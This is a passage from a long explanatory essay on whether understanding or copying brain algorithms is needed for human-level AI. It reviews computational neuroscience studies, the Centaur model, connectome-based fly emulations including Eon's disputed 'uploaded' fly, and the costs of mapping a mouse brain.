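If people stopped at a match, they would check (n + 1)/2 of the n digits on average when the answer is yes, so response times should rise half as fast for yes answers as for no answers. They didn't, which counts against stopping early. The fact that times rose at all counts against comparing all the digits at once at full speed. Sternberg concluded that people go through the whole list one digit at a time. But James Townsend pointed out in the 1970s that people might compare all the digits at once while dividing a fixed mental capacity among them. With six digits, each comparison would run at a sixth of full speed and take 6 × 38 = 228 milliseconds, the same as checking the digits one by one, so the response times couldn't settle which method people use.

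Errors can also provide clues that correct answers do not. A child who says that 52 − 38 is 26 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column. If she also says that 61 − 27 is 46, she probably works column by column and never borrows.

Mental limits can help for the same reason. In *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, researchers trained recurrent networks on a task that people had also performed. Without limits, the networks found the best strategy and did not behave like people. A limit on processing pushed them towards solving the problem in stages, and limits on working memory affected how much they relied on reconsidering alternatives. The network with all the limits the researchers had inferred from people's behaviour matched the human responses best. The study also suggests that there are no sharp boundaries between these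 strategies, so there may be no exact answer to which one a brain uses.

Neural recordings can distinguish procedures that give the same output. Many animals have cells that respond to movement in one direction, say to the right, and two classic models explain how. Both start with two neighbouring light sensors. In a model based on a weevil, the circuit delays the left sensor's signal and multiplies it by the right sensor's. A spot moving to the right makes the two signals arrive together and produces a strong response. In a model based on a rabbit, light on the left sensor excites the cell, but a delayed signal from the right sensor can block that excitation. A spot moving to the left reaches the right sensor first, so the blocking signal arrives in time to cancel the response.

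The biologist Matthew Cobb writes in *The Idea of the Brain* that supporters of the two models have argued for more than fifty years. A 2017 wiring diagram of the fruit fly's motion circuit showed which synapses excite and which inhibit, but it didn't show which model was right. Recordings have helped somewhat more. In 2016, Jürgen Haag and colleagues stimulated neighbouring points in a fly's eye and found that the response to motion was boosted in one direction and suppressed in the other. Two years later, another team recorded the voltage inside one type of direction-sensitive cell and explained its preference for one direction without the boost.

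### Thirty neurons in a crab's stomach

The stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters contains about thirty neurons and produces the rhythms that move the stomach. Researchers have known its wiring for decades. According to Cobb, Eve Marder's group, which has studied it for much of that time, still can't fully explain how even some small parts of it work. The same neuron can behave very differently in different animals, and a cell's composition and function can change over time.

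A 2004 simulation by Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder shows one reason why the wiring isn't enough. They ran about 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, varying the cells' properties and the strengths of the connections. More than 400,000 versions produced a realistic rhythm, some with very different settings. If thirty neurons are this hard to explain, the complexity brake looks like a real obstacle to explaining a brain with tens of billions.

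Byrnes is more optimistic in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. He quotes Cobb's account, which he says he has not checked, and agrees that brains probably do some useful things in ways nobody will ever work out. But he argues that if a circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code to do the same. One line of Python is enough to reproduce the ganglion's rhythm, much like the sine wave in his argument about the lifetime anchor.

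He gives a man-made example of a simple function with a baffling mechanism. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit told two tones apart with only 37 logic gates, which seemed too few for the task. It exploited physical quirks of the chip and behaved differently on other chips of the same model. An engineer who wants to tell two tones apart can ignore this mechanism and count how many times the signal rises in a second.

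Byrnes's reply holds up fairly well for the ganglion. A single sine wave would not keep a crab alive, because several groups of muscles have to move in the right order, even when temperature changes speed the rhythm up or slow it down. But a programmer can meet these requirements with a few waves that share an adjustable speed and keep fixed offsets from one another, without knowing how the crab's neurons do it.

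The reply is weaker for the cortex. The purpose of the stomach's rhythm is easy to see by watching it, and a program that serves that purpose is then trivial to write. Byrnes thinks the cortex's job is to make predictions and use them to choose actions that bring reward. AI researchers have had much the same aim for decades, but knowing the aim was not enough for them to work out how to achieve it.

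Byrnes is much less sure that his claim applies to the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct might help in 500 kinds of situation and do harm in 499 others, with no tidy explanation of what it computes. He expects human intelligence to be easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons, because engineers know which human abilities they want to reproduce, while a quirk of a worm's neuron could be an accident or could help in a situation that arises once in five generations. He calls his belief that we already vaguely understand the cortical algorithms a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling", and acknowledges that plenty of neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries.

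Byrnes is optimistic about working out the brain's learning algorithm. Even if he is right, this does not support the claim that the algorithms the brain uses to perform cognitive tasks are the bottleneck for human-level AI.

### Letting computers search

Some researchers now use computers to search for the procedure behind a person's or animal's choices, instead of inventing candidates by hand. They usually begin with very simple tasks, such as *reversal learning*, in which an animal repeatedly chooses between two options. One option gives a reward more often than the other, and the two occasionally switch without warning.

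Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to predict each subject's next choice from its earlier choices and rewards. Most of the networks fitted to animals needed only one to four units, few enough for the researchers to see how they worked. Across six tasks and eight datasets from monkeys, rats, mice and people, the tiny networks predicted choices better than hand-made models that tracked the same number of changing quantities. The comparison covered more than 30 hand-made models on animal tasks and more than ten on human tasks.

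A one-unit network has a single internal quantity, which the researchers expressed as the subject's preference for option 1 over option 2:

L = ln[P(option 1) / P(option 2)].

When L is zero, the subject is indifferent. The researchers plotted how much L changes after each combination of choice and reward so that they could compare a network with standard theories. A Bayesian learner with the built-in knowledge that one option is always better treats a failure of option 1 as a success of option 2. A simpler learner, which keeps a running value for each option, drifts towards indifference after failures. The network fitted to one monkey's choices also drifted towards indifference.

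A two-unit network revealed a learning rule that the standard models lacked. Suppose the monkey values option 1 at 0.8 and option 2 at 0.3, then chooses option 1 and gets nothing. In the standard models, repeated failure lowers the value of option 1 towards zero. In the network, that value moved towards 0.3, the value of option 2. When the researchers added this rule to a standard model, its predictions became nearly as good as the network's.

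The method needs a lot of data. The networks beat the hand-made models only after 500 to 3,000 trials per subject, while the human experiments had 150 to 200. To reduce the data needed, the researchers first trained a large network on all the subjects together, then trained small ones to imitate its predictions for each individual. For one representative mouse, this cut the trials needed from 3,000 to 350. They also tested the method on simulated learners whose procedures they knew, and the tiny networks predicted their choices as well as the true model did.

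Ji-An and colleagues also found a real case of Anderson's problem. Earlier researchers had studied an artificial agent that learned a more complicated choice task. They concluded from patterns in its choices and prediction errors that it used a model of the task to work out the value of each option. Those patterns were also compatible with Bayesian learning, and the new analysis showed that the agent's preferences changed much more like those of a Bayesian learner.

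Somebody still has to interpret a network. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to skip this step in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*. They had a language model write short Python programs, each a theory of how a subject learns from rewards. A computer fitted each program to the data and scored its predictions, and the language model then wrote new programs based on the most successful ones. On data from people, rats and fruit flies, the best programs predicted choices more accurately than the leading models that scientists had written for each species. Others can read and run these programs, which is close to what understanding a task at the algorithmic level requires. But the search selected programs for their predictions, so a program could fit the choices and still work differently from the brain.

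The most ambitious of these projects covers many kinds of task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and described each experiment in ordinary language. They then built a model called Centaur by training an existing language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained only new ones, amounting to 0.15% of the total, which took about five days on one chip.

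Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it had not been trained on, and did so better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average loss was 0.44, which means it typically gave a 64% probability to the choice a person made. The loss was 0.56 (57%) for the specialised models and 0.58 (56%) for Llama without the extra training. Centaur kept its advantage when the researchers replaced the spaceships in one experiment with magic carpets. It also kept it on a gambling task with three options, though none of the gambling tasks in its training had exactly three. People tended to take longer over choices Centaur was less certain about, and its uncertainty predicted their response times better than the other models did.

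Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven, and that it could be made to output reaction times of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for several tasks with an order to give the same answer every time. Centaur often still predicted what people had done under the original instructions, which suggests that it relies partly on statistical patterns in the sequence of choices. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found that the choices Centaur generated itself differed systematically from people's. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike results when Centaur generated its own choices, but in only three tasks.

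The memory test is especially informative because a limit on what people can hold in mind is one of the best clues to how they think. Centaur matches human choices in many experiments without sharing that limit, so it falls well short of matching the process behind them. It may still help psychologists find a better theory. If Centaur can predict a choice that a simple theory gets wrong, the behaviour has a regularity that the theory doesn't capture.

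None of these three projects has produced an algorithm that is known to have improved an AI system. Centaur scored slightly better than Llama on some standard machine learning tests, but this came from additional training data, not from a procedure extracted from people. The small tasks are also an unpromising place to look for improvements. The tiny networks predicted animals' choices better than models of an ideal learner did, which means the animals were not doing the task as well as possible. An engineer who copied a monkey's rule for valuing two options would probably get a worse program than existing ones. Zador and colleagues, who want neuroscience and AI to work together, still described the two fields in 2026 as "only loosely interconnected".

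### Twelve years of forecasts

In November 2014, Gary Marcus and Jeremy Freeman published *The Future of the Brain*, a collection of essays by leading neuroscientists. Many described new tools that Live Science's *'The Future of the Brain'* said at the time might permanently change the course of brain science. The editors invited readers to check the predictions a decade later. Mineault (2026) did so in August in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, which gives some idea of how fast the field is moving.

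The plans for collecting data did well. The Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle had promised maps of how neurons differ in their genes, shapes and electrical properties, how they connect, and how they respond to sights and other stimuli. It has delivered the maps, and anyone can download them. Mineault concludes that a detailed roadmap backed by a budget and an organisation can generally achieve its goals.

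The Human Brain Project, which had about a billion euros and ten years to build large simulations of rodent and human brains, did much worse. It removed its founder, Henry Markram, from the leadership in 2015 and turned partly to building software and databases for neuroscientists. Matteo Carandini, a contributor to the book, had warned that simulating every subcellular detail would probably not reveal the underlying computations, and that scientists didn't know most of those details.

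Mineault also finds that the tools for analysing data have mostly changed little since 2014. The microprocessor study found these tools inadequate, and they are the part of neuroscience that matters most for working out the brain's algorithms. Kording seems to have been right in 2011 about where the bottleneck would move. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review for 2026, quoted in The Sociable's *Dystopian mind-reading, brain control tech is not imminent* (2026), says that the necessary theoretical understanding of how human neural circuits work is "still limited to only a few areas of the brain" and describes most advances as incremental.

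Better experiments could help. Optogenetics, which won a Nobel Prize in 2026, uses light to control neurons millisecond by millisecond, so researchers can interfere with a circuit far more precisely than by destroying part of it. But new tools also reveal complications. DT Next's *Optogenetics wins the Nobel* describes 2025 studies that found that an animal making a decision uses neurons well beyond the areas scientists usually associate with decisions. That makes it harder to isolate one computation, which is what Jonas and Kording wanted to do.

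This slow progress is a poor guide to the distant future, since Mineault also concludes that people are very bad at predicting technologies that improve exponentially. He credits advances in AI with helping to produce better atlases, tools and models of the brain, and Castro and colleagues have already used a language model to propose theories of behaviour. If AI speeds up the search for the brain's algorithms, researchers may find many of them only after machines have become very capable by other means.

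## Can a brain be copied without understanding its algorithms?

Eve Marder's group has spent decades studying the thirty or so neurons that drive a crab's stomach and still can't fully explain them. An engineer who only wanted to copy those neurons could do without the explanation. Whole brain emulation applies the same idea to an entire brain. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom assume that engineers would need a complete record of a brain's small parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, but no theory of how the parts together recognise a face or plan a holiday.

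### From tissue to simulation

The fruit fly has the largest brain that researchers have mapped completely. They start with a dead animal. They fix its brain with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals, set it in resin and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs each slice, and software follows every branch of every neuron from one image to the next to rebuild its shape. The software sometimes fuses two neurons or cuts one short, so people have to proofread its work. FlyWire, the project that published the first complete map of an adult fly's brain in 2024, counted 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading the first version took 33 person-years, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

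The engineers then have to give the neurons and synapses their properties. A connectome shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how strong a signal each synapse passes on or how easily each neuron fires. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, made the simplest assumptions they could. They modelled every neuron as a *leaky integrate-and-fire* unit, which behaves like a leaking bucket that tips over when it is full. In simplified form, the neuron's voltage V changes at each small time step by the rule

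V(t+1) = λV(t) + c Σⱼ nⱼ sⱼ(t).

Here nⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j, with a minus sign if j inhibits its targets, and sⱼ(t) is 1 if j fires at time t and 0 if it doesn't. The constant λ is the fraction of the voltage that remains after the leak, and c is the effect of one synapse. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V goes back to zero.

Suppose a neuron has 20 synapses from an excitatory neuron A and 10 from an inhibitory neuron B, with λ = 0.9, c = 0.2 and a threshold of 7. When A fires once, V rises to 4. If A fires again at the next step, V becomes 3.6 + 4 = 7.6 and the neuron fires. If B fires at the same time as A's second signal, V reaches only 5.6 and the neuron does not fire. But a small error in λ, which nobody measured, can change the outcome. If the true value is 0.7, A's two signals bring V to only 6.8, and the neuron does not fire even without B.

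Much of the fly model depends on values of this kind. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what the researchers measured from what they assumed.

| Ingredient | Source in the 2024 fly model |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | The map |
| Number of synapses in each connection | The map |
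| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | A program's prediction from the images |
| Effect of one synapse | One number for the whole brain, set by trial and error |
| Leak, threshold and delay | The same values for every neuron |
| Changes through learning | Left out |

Finally, the engineers run the model and check it against a living animal. Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and the activity spread through a few synapses to a motor neuron called MN9, which makes a fly extend its proboscis to eat. They also used the model to predict which neurons along the way would cause the same movement without any sugar. When experimenters used light to activate those neurons in live flies, some predictions held and others failed.

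This is evidence for the copying strategy, because nobody had to work out how a fly decides to eat before building the model. Feeding at the taste of sugar is close to a reflex, though. Schons (2026) points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain so it wouldn't interfere with the feeding response, and that the model didn't fly, learn or court a mate.

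### How much detail is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels of detail, from treating the brain as a few large modules to tracking quantum effects. The 2024 fly model belongs at their fourth level, which represents each neuron by its firing and each synapse by its strength. The fifth adds the electrical behaviour of different stretches of a neuron's membrane, including the channels that let ions through. The sixth adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants thought one of these three levels would be enough, though a couple thought engineers might at first have to model the states of protein complexes.

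The choice of level affects how much computing power is needed and what the engineers must scan. The roadmap's estimate of the computing power rises from 10¹⁸ operations a second at the fourth level to 10²⁵ at the sixth. Images that show the shape of a synapse well enough for the fourth level may contain no information about the molecules that the sixth requires.

Emulation is practical only if the details stop mattering below some level, a property Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*. Gases have this property, so an engineer can predict the pressure in a tank from its volume, its temperature and the amount of gas, without following any molecule. Nobody has shown where the corresponding level lies in a brain, and scanning more tissue at the same resolution can't reveal it. Researchers have to build models at different levels and see which ones go wrong.

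Schons concludes that the central difficulty in this work is getting the data to set the neurons' parameters correctly. Computing power is not the obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of natural speed. But they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and MRI is far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

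### Hanson's bet on simple cells

The economist Robin Hanson argued for emulation in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Ordinary AI needs a working substitute for nearly everything useful that a brain does, while an emulation only needs one for what a brain cell does for the brain, which is to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out. A cell also feeds and defends itself, but a model of the cell can leave that out.

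An emulation also needs scans and fast computers, but Hanson thinks that the simpler the brain's cells are, the less engineers will have to scan and compute. He bets that a brain cell is easier to model than a whole brain. In the parts of the brain that people have already emulated, such as the first stages of sight and hearing, the cells' contribution looks simple. He doubts that a simple program could replace a whole brain, because a brain does such a wide range of things. He says people who expect ordinary AI to come first must believe that intelligence is simple but that evolution happened to build it from cells that nobody can simplify.

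Brain cells may not be simple. One reader of the post, who had worked in a lab that simulated neural networks, replied that a network of crude neurons is much easier to model than one realistic neuron. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cell from a rat's cortex, and the networks needed five to eight layers to do it well. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulated cell, a single hidden layer was enough. A neuron can therefore be fairly complicated, but the study also partly supports Hanson, because the researchers found a substitute for the cell without working out its procedure. They could do this because the simulation, unlike living neurons, could supply as many examples of its inputs and outputs as they wanted.

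I think a more serious problem with the comparison is that Hanson assumes people must find the substitute for a brain themselves. Training can produce it instead. If a simple learning algorithm is enough to produce intelligence, ordinary AI could achieve it even if intelligence is as complicated as he supposes.

According to AI Impacts' summary, Allen objects that even with good scans, engineers would still need to know how the brain's parts behave. Besides a general model of a neuron, they need the right leak, threshold and synaptic strengths for each cell, or a reliable way to infer them from the scan.

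### How much understanding has to come first?

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote brain emulation, accepts that a scan isn't enough but thinks engineers can get the missing information by measurement. He treats the task as *system identification*, the engineers' term for working out the rule a device follows from records of its inputs and outputs. Nobody could do this for a whole brain at once, so he proposes dividing the brain into pieces small enough to work out separately.

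A simplified example shows why this helps. A box with 20 inputs, each either on or off, has 2²⁰ input patterns, or about a million. Suppose its anatomy reveals two smaller boxes with ten inputs each, and each sends a single on-or-off output to a third box. If we can observe the boxes inside, we need to test only 1,024 + 1,024 + 4 = 2,052 patterns. The anatomy shows where to divide the system, and recordings from living tissue show what each piece does. Koene stressed in a 2012 paper on the fundamentals of emulation that such recordings are important for discovering how fine the measurements have to be.

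In Koene's approach, engineers need to understand small pieces of tissue but not how those pieces together produce thought. They also need hypotheses about which signals matter, and they revise these hypotheses when a model fails.

Byrnes expects people to build AI from the brain's learning algorithm before anyone emulates a human brain. He reasons, as he did about the stomach ganglion, that an engineer who knows what a circuit is for can ignore its neurons' peculiarities. Someone copying the circuit without that knowledge can't tell which peculiarities are safe to ignore, and so has to reproduce many of them. Copying would be much easier for someone who understood the brain well enough to know what to leave out, but anyone who understood the cortex that well could probably build a brainlike AI without a copy. Byrnes still supported mapping connectomes in a 2023 post, partly because he hopes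 they will reveal how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce human social instincts.

The two views disagree about whether measurement can outrun theory. So far the evidence comes mainly from small animals.

### Forty years with the worm

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers published its connectome in 1986 and have since mapped nine more worms. Yet nobody has built an emulation that reproduces the worm's behavior in general, and critics often cite this as a sign that copying doesn't work.

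Schons blames a lack of recordings. The best experiments have recorded about half the worm's neurons at once when researchers held it still, and less than a third when it could crawl. A crawling worm's head is about 50 micrometres across and swings nearly twice that distance each second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't yet follow. The worm has the smallest brain of the animals commonly used in this research, but its movement makes it harder in some ways to record than a larger animal that keeps still.

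Other work supports Allen's point more directly. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton activated neurons in the worm one at a time with light and measured how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't spread as a model based on the wiring predicted. Some of the difference came from chemicals that neurons release into the surrounding fluid. These reach other cells without a synapse, so even a perfect map of the worm's synapses would miss them. On the other hand, the researchers found this by measuring responses, as Koene recommends, and didn't need to know what the worm was computing.

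### A fly model that learned to see

In 2024, Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues filled the gaps in a map differently, by training a model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections among 64 types of cell from the connectome but left the properties of the neurons and synapses open. They then trained the model to detect motion in videos, adjusting the unknown values as engineers adjust the weights of any neural network. Although they used no recordings of neural activity in training, the activity of the model's cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. In particular, the cells known to respond to movement in one direction did so in the model too.

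Researchers had argued for fifty years about how those cells work, and a wiring diagram had not settled the question. Combining the wiring with the task was enough to predict much of what the cells do.

The researchers didn't need to know the fly's algorithm for seeing motion to build the model, because training found values that made the circuit work. They did need to know that the circuit's function is to detect motion, which in Marr's terms is knowledge at the computational level, and this knowledge made up for measurements nobody had. The method is much harder to apply to regions whose function nobody can state, including most of the human cortex. The result is also a generic visual system rather than a copy of one fly's. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* notes that the model uses a circuit template based on many instances of the same circuit in the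 connectome.

### The fly that Eon "uploaded"

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head, turned towards a smell and ate. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" with only four ingredients: the graph of connections, weights based on the number of synapses, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. These are the ingredients of Shiu's model, which Eon had connected to a simulated body. Shiu had by then become the company's head of engineering.

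Independent researchers soon asked how much of the behaviour came from the brain. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* notes that the model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. A fly's brain sends commands to the legs through a separate nerve cord, which FlyWire's map of the brain doesn't include. Carboncopies concluded that the walking and grooming were routines in the body model, and that the connectome only triggered them. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes the company's method slightly differently, as a network trained to walk by reinforcement learning. On either account, the detailed leg movements did not come from the fly's wiring.

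The display of the fly's brain activity is also misleading. According to Carboncopies, the neurons flashing on screen come from the Lappalainen model, but the Shiu model produced the commands.

In *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues tested how much a lifelike walk can prove. They connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. The body sent sensory signals to the worm's connectome, and an artificial network learned by reinforcement to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain a method for walking on six of them. The trained network had learned to produce the walk from whatever signals it received.

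This doesn't prove that Eon's fly was equally empty, but it shows that a convincing demonstration would need a control. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests asking whether a randomly connected brain could do the same thing. Turaga told The Transmitter that nobody could tell whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random network, because the company had not published the details of its method. The 91% means little without that comparison. Shiu agreed that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

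Later in the year, Janelia Research Campus in Virginia released the *Male CNS Connectome*, a continuous map of both the brain and the nerve cord of one male fly. The map makes it possible, at least in principle, to drive a virtual body through the fly's own wiring. Hobbyists used it to make virtual flies play video games, including Beat Saber, in which a player slices blocks in time to music. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not form a complete loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly acknowledged that it had overlearned one song and could not play others. Mineault writes that getting a complete loop to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

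Carboncopies proposes judging an emulation by its internal activity rather than its performance. A fly's brain contains a ring of neurons that acts as a compass, and the active spot moves round the ring as the fly turns. A faithful copy should do the same, and its state should change as a real fly's does even when it isn't performing a task. This test is stricter than checking whether the copy eats virtual sugar, but it is harder to carry out because someone has to record the same activity in a living fly.

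### What would a mouse cost?

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly's. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project might take up to 17 years.

Proofreading is the largest part of mapping a mouse brain because mouse neurons branch so much. Schons says a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or a year's work for about 1.4 million people.

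Schons now thinks a full map is possible in about five years for $100 million, though later in the same essay he puts the first one in the "low hundreds of millions". The higher figure seems safer. A Google tool called PATHFINDER reportedly cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives roughly $90–260 million, and imaging brings the total to about $290–560 million. Imaging would also have to become cheaper for the total to reach $100 million. That may happen, because researchers can now use a polymer to swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, which lets them trace neurons with ordinary light microscopes. The research organisation E11 Bio is also developing protein labels that would give each neuron its own colour code.

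These falling prices apply only to mapping the wiring, not to recording activity. Today's best optical methods can record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion a second, 700 times as many, and he doesn't expect this to become feasible in the near term. He suggests instead learning to infer a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, which researchers can measure in dead tissue, though he calls this approach speculative. It would need examples of animals whose activity and wiring are both known. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google has been collecting one such example from a larval zebrafish. The team recorded about 70,000 neurons during behaviour, then scanned the same fish's brain.

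Schons guesses that a mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s. He allows for costs ten times higher and a delay of 20 to 50 years in the human case. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals or people, so they would be typical brains without any individual's memories. On this timetable, emulation is unlikely to be the quickest route to human-level AI unless progress on other routes slows a great deal.

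### Copying from recordings

Another way to copy a brain is to train a network to predict its activity without knowing the wiring. In April 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues in the MICrONS project, a large study of the mouse visual cortex, published such a model. Weiler explains in *Building AI simulations of the human brain* that they trained it on brain activity recorded while mice watched action movies. According to The Transmitter, the recordings came from about 135,000 neurons, and the model could predict responses in new mice and to new kinds of images. It could also predict some anatomical facts that it had not seen in training, such as a neuron's type.

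The 135,000 neurons are about 0.2% of a mouse's brain, and all of them are in the visual cortex. The model predicts how those cells respond to what the mouse sees, but it doesn't reproduce the mouse's decisions about where to go next. Meta's TRIBE v2, released in March 2026, uses more than 1,000 hours of brain scans to cover the whole human cortex, but each point in such a scan averages the activity of a great many neurons.

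This approach avoids most of the measurements that emulation needs, but there is also much less reason to expect the copy to work as the brain does, because only the model's outputs correspond to neurons. Its internal parts are those of an artificial network.

On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Brunton and Mineault on such models. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they argued over whether a model's success at prediction makes it useful for explaining the brain, and whether an explanation must include the body. Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on the bet that these models will keep improving with more data, as language models did.

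Brunton's sphinx paper starts from the idea that an animal's intelligence comes from the interaction between its nervous system and its body, which suggests why the body matters to her. On that view, a model of the cortex alone would leave out part of the process. Mineault helped write a 2024 roadmap that proposed building digital twins of sensory systems and of whole animals with bodies, as part of a programme to make AI safer. His post on the flies also shows that he doesn't treat every model built from brain data as an explanation.

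Good experimental evidence supports the doubts about prediction. Researchers usually test whether an artificial network's activity predicts a neuron's. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Canada also tested the reverse. Suppose a network has one unit that responds to shape and another that responds to background texture, while the neurons respond only to shape. The network can predict the neurons perfectly by ignoring its texture unit, but the neurons can't predict that unit. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* reports that the team found this kind of mismatch using 1,320 images of objects. The vision networks predicted a primate's neurons fairly well, but the neurons were much worse at predicting many of the networks' features. There was no such imbalance between the neurons of two animals. WAM's *Study finds AI processes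 visual information differently from human brain* (2026) adds that the researchers warned that relying on such models could lead to misleading conclusions.

Even a model with no such mismatch might be too complicated to learn from. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick says that "you can't explain one black box with another black box." *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, in The Transmitter, likewise argues that AI models can predict but cannot yet explain, and that people still have to reduce the mass of data to something they can apply to new problems.

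But researchers can study a predictive model much more easily than a brain, and sometimes this does lead to an explanation. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026) describes how Cowley, Pillow and Matthew Smith trained a large model to predict neurons in V4, a middle stage of a macaque's visual system, then compressed it to about a thousandth of its size. The small model was simple enough for them to see that its neurons all began with the same basic features, such as edges and colours, and then combined them in different ways. One group responded to dots. The mouse model also helped explain how neurons are connected. Andreas Tolias, one of its creators, told Neuroscience News, for *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function*, that neurons tend to connect to others that respond to the same kind of feature, more than to those that respond to the same part of the scene.

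These findings are modest, and people had to work to extract them. They suggest that a good predictive model makes the search for an explanation easier but doesn't replace it. Building AI may not require an explanation, though. If a network could predict a whole human brain's activity accurately enough to choose what the person would say and do next, it might do a person's work even if nobody understood the network, Pavlick's second black box. This isn't possible for now because nobody can collect enough recordings from a human brain.

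### What a copier still has to know

Copying a brain does not require the kind of knowledge that, according to the bottleneck argument, is missing. For example, the virtual fly extended its proboscis in response to sugar, although its makers had not programmed a rule for eating.

Copying a brain still requires knowledge of its parts. Engineers have to know how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs, which chemicals alter that behaviour, and how to read both from a scan. In Marr's terms, this knowledge belongs to the implementation level. It can be hard to get even for the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans.

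The engineers also have to know how experience changes the brain's parts. Shiu's fly model has fixed connections, so it can't learn. A human copy with the same limitation might answer questions about its past but couldn't retain anything it heard today. Human-level AI must be able to learn a new trade, so the copy would need rules for when each synapse grows stronger or weaker. These rules make up the brain's learning algorithm, or a large part of it. The engineers could perhaps measure the rules synapse by synapse without understanding why they produce learning together.

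Anyone copying a brain also needs a way to find out why a copy doesn't work. A first attempt at a human emulation would probably fall silent or fire uncontrollably, and the fault could lie in any of billions of values. An engineer who knows what a circuit is supposed to do can look for where it fails, or train the unknown values until it works, as researchers did with the fly's visual system. Without recordings or some knowledge of the task, the engineer can only train the whole model until it behaves like a person. But with enough training, even a model of a worm's brain can make a fly's body walk, so an emulation repaired this way might work well but get very little of its ability from the brain it was copied from.
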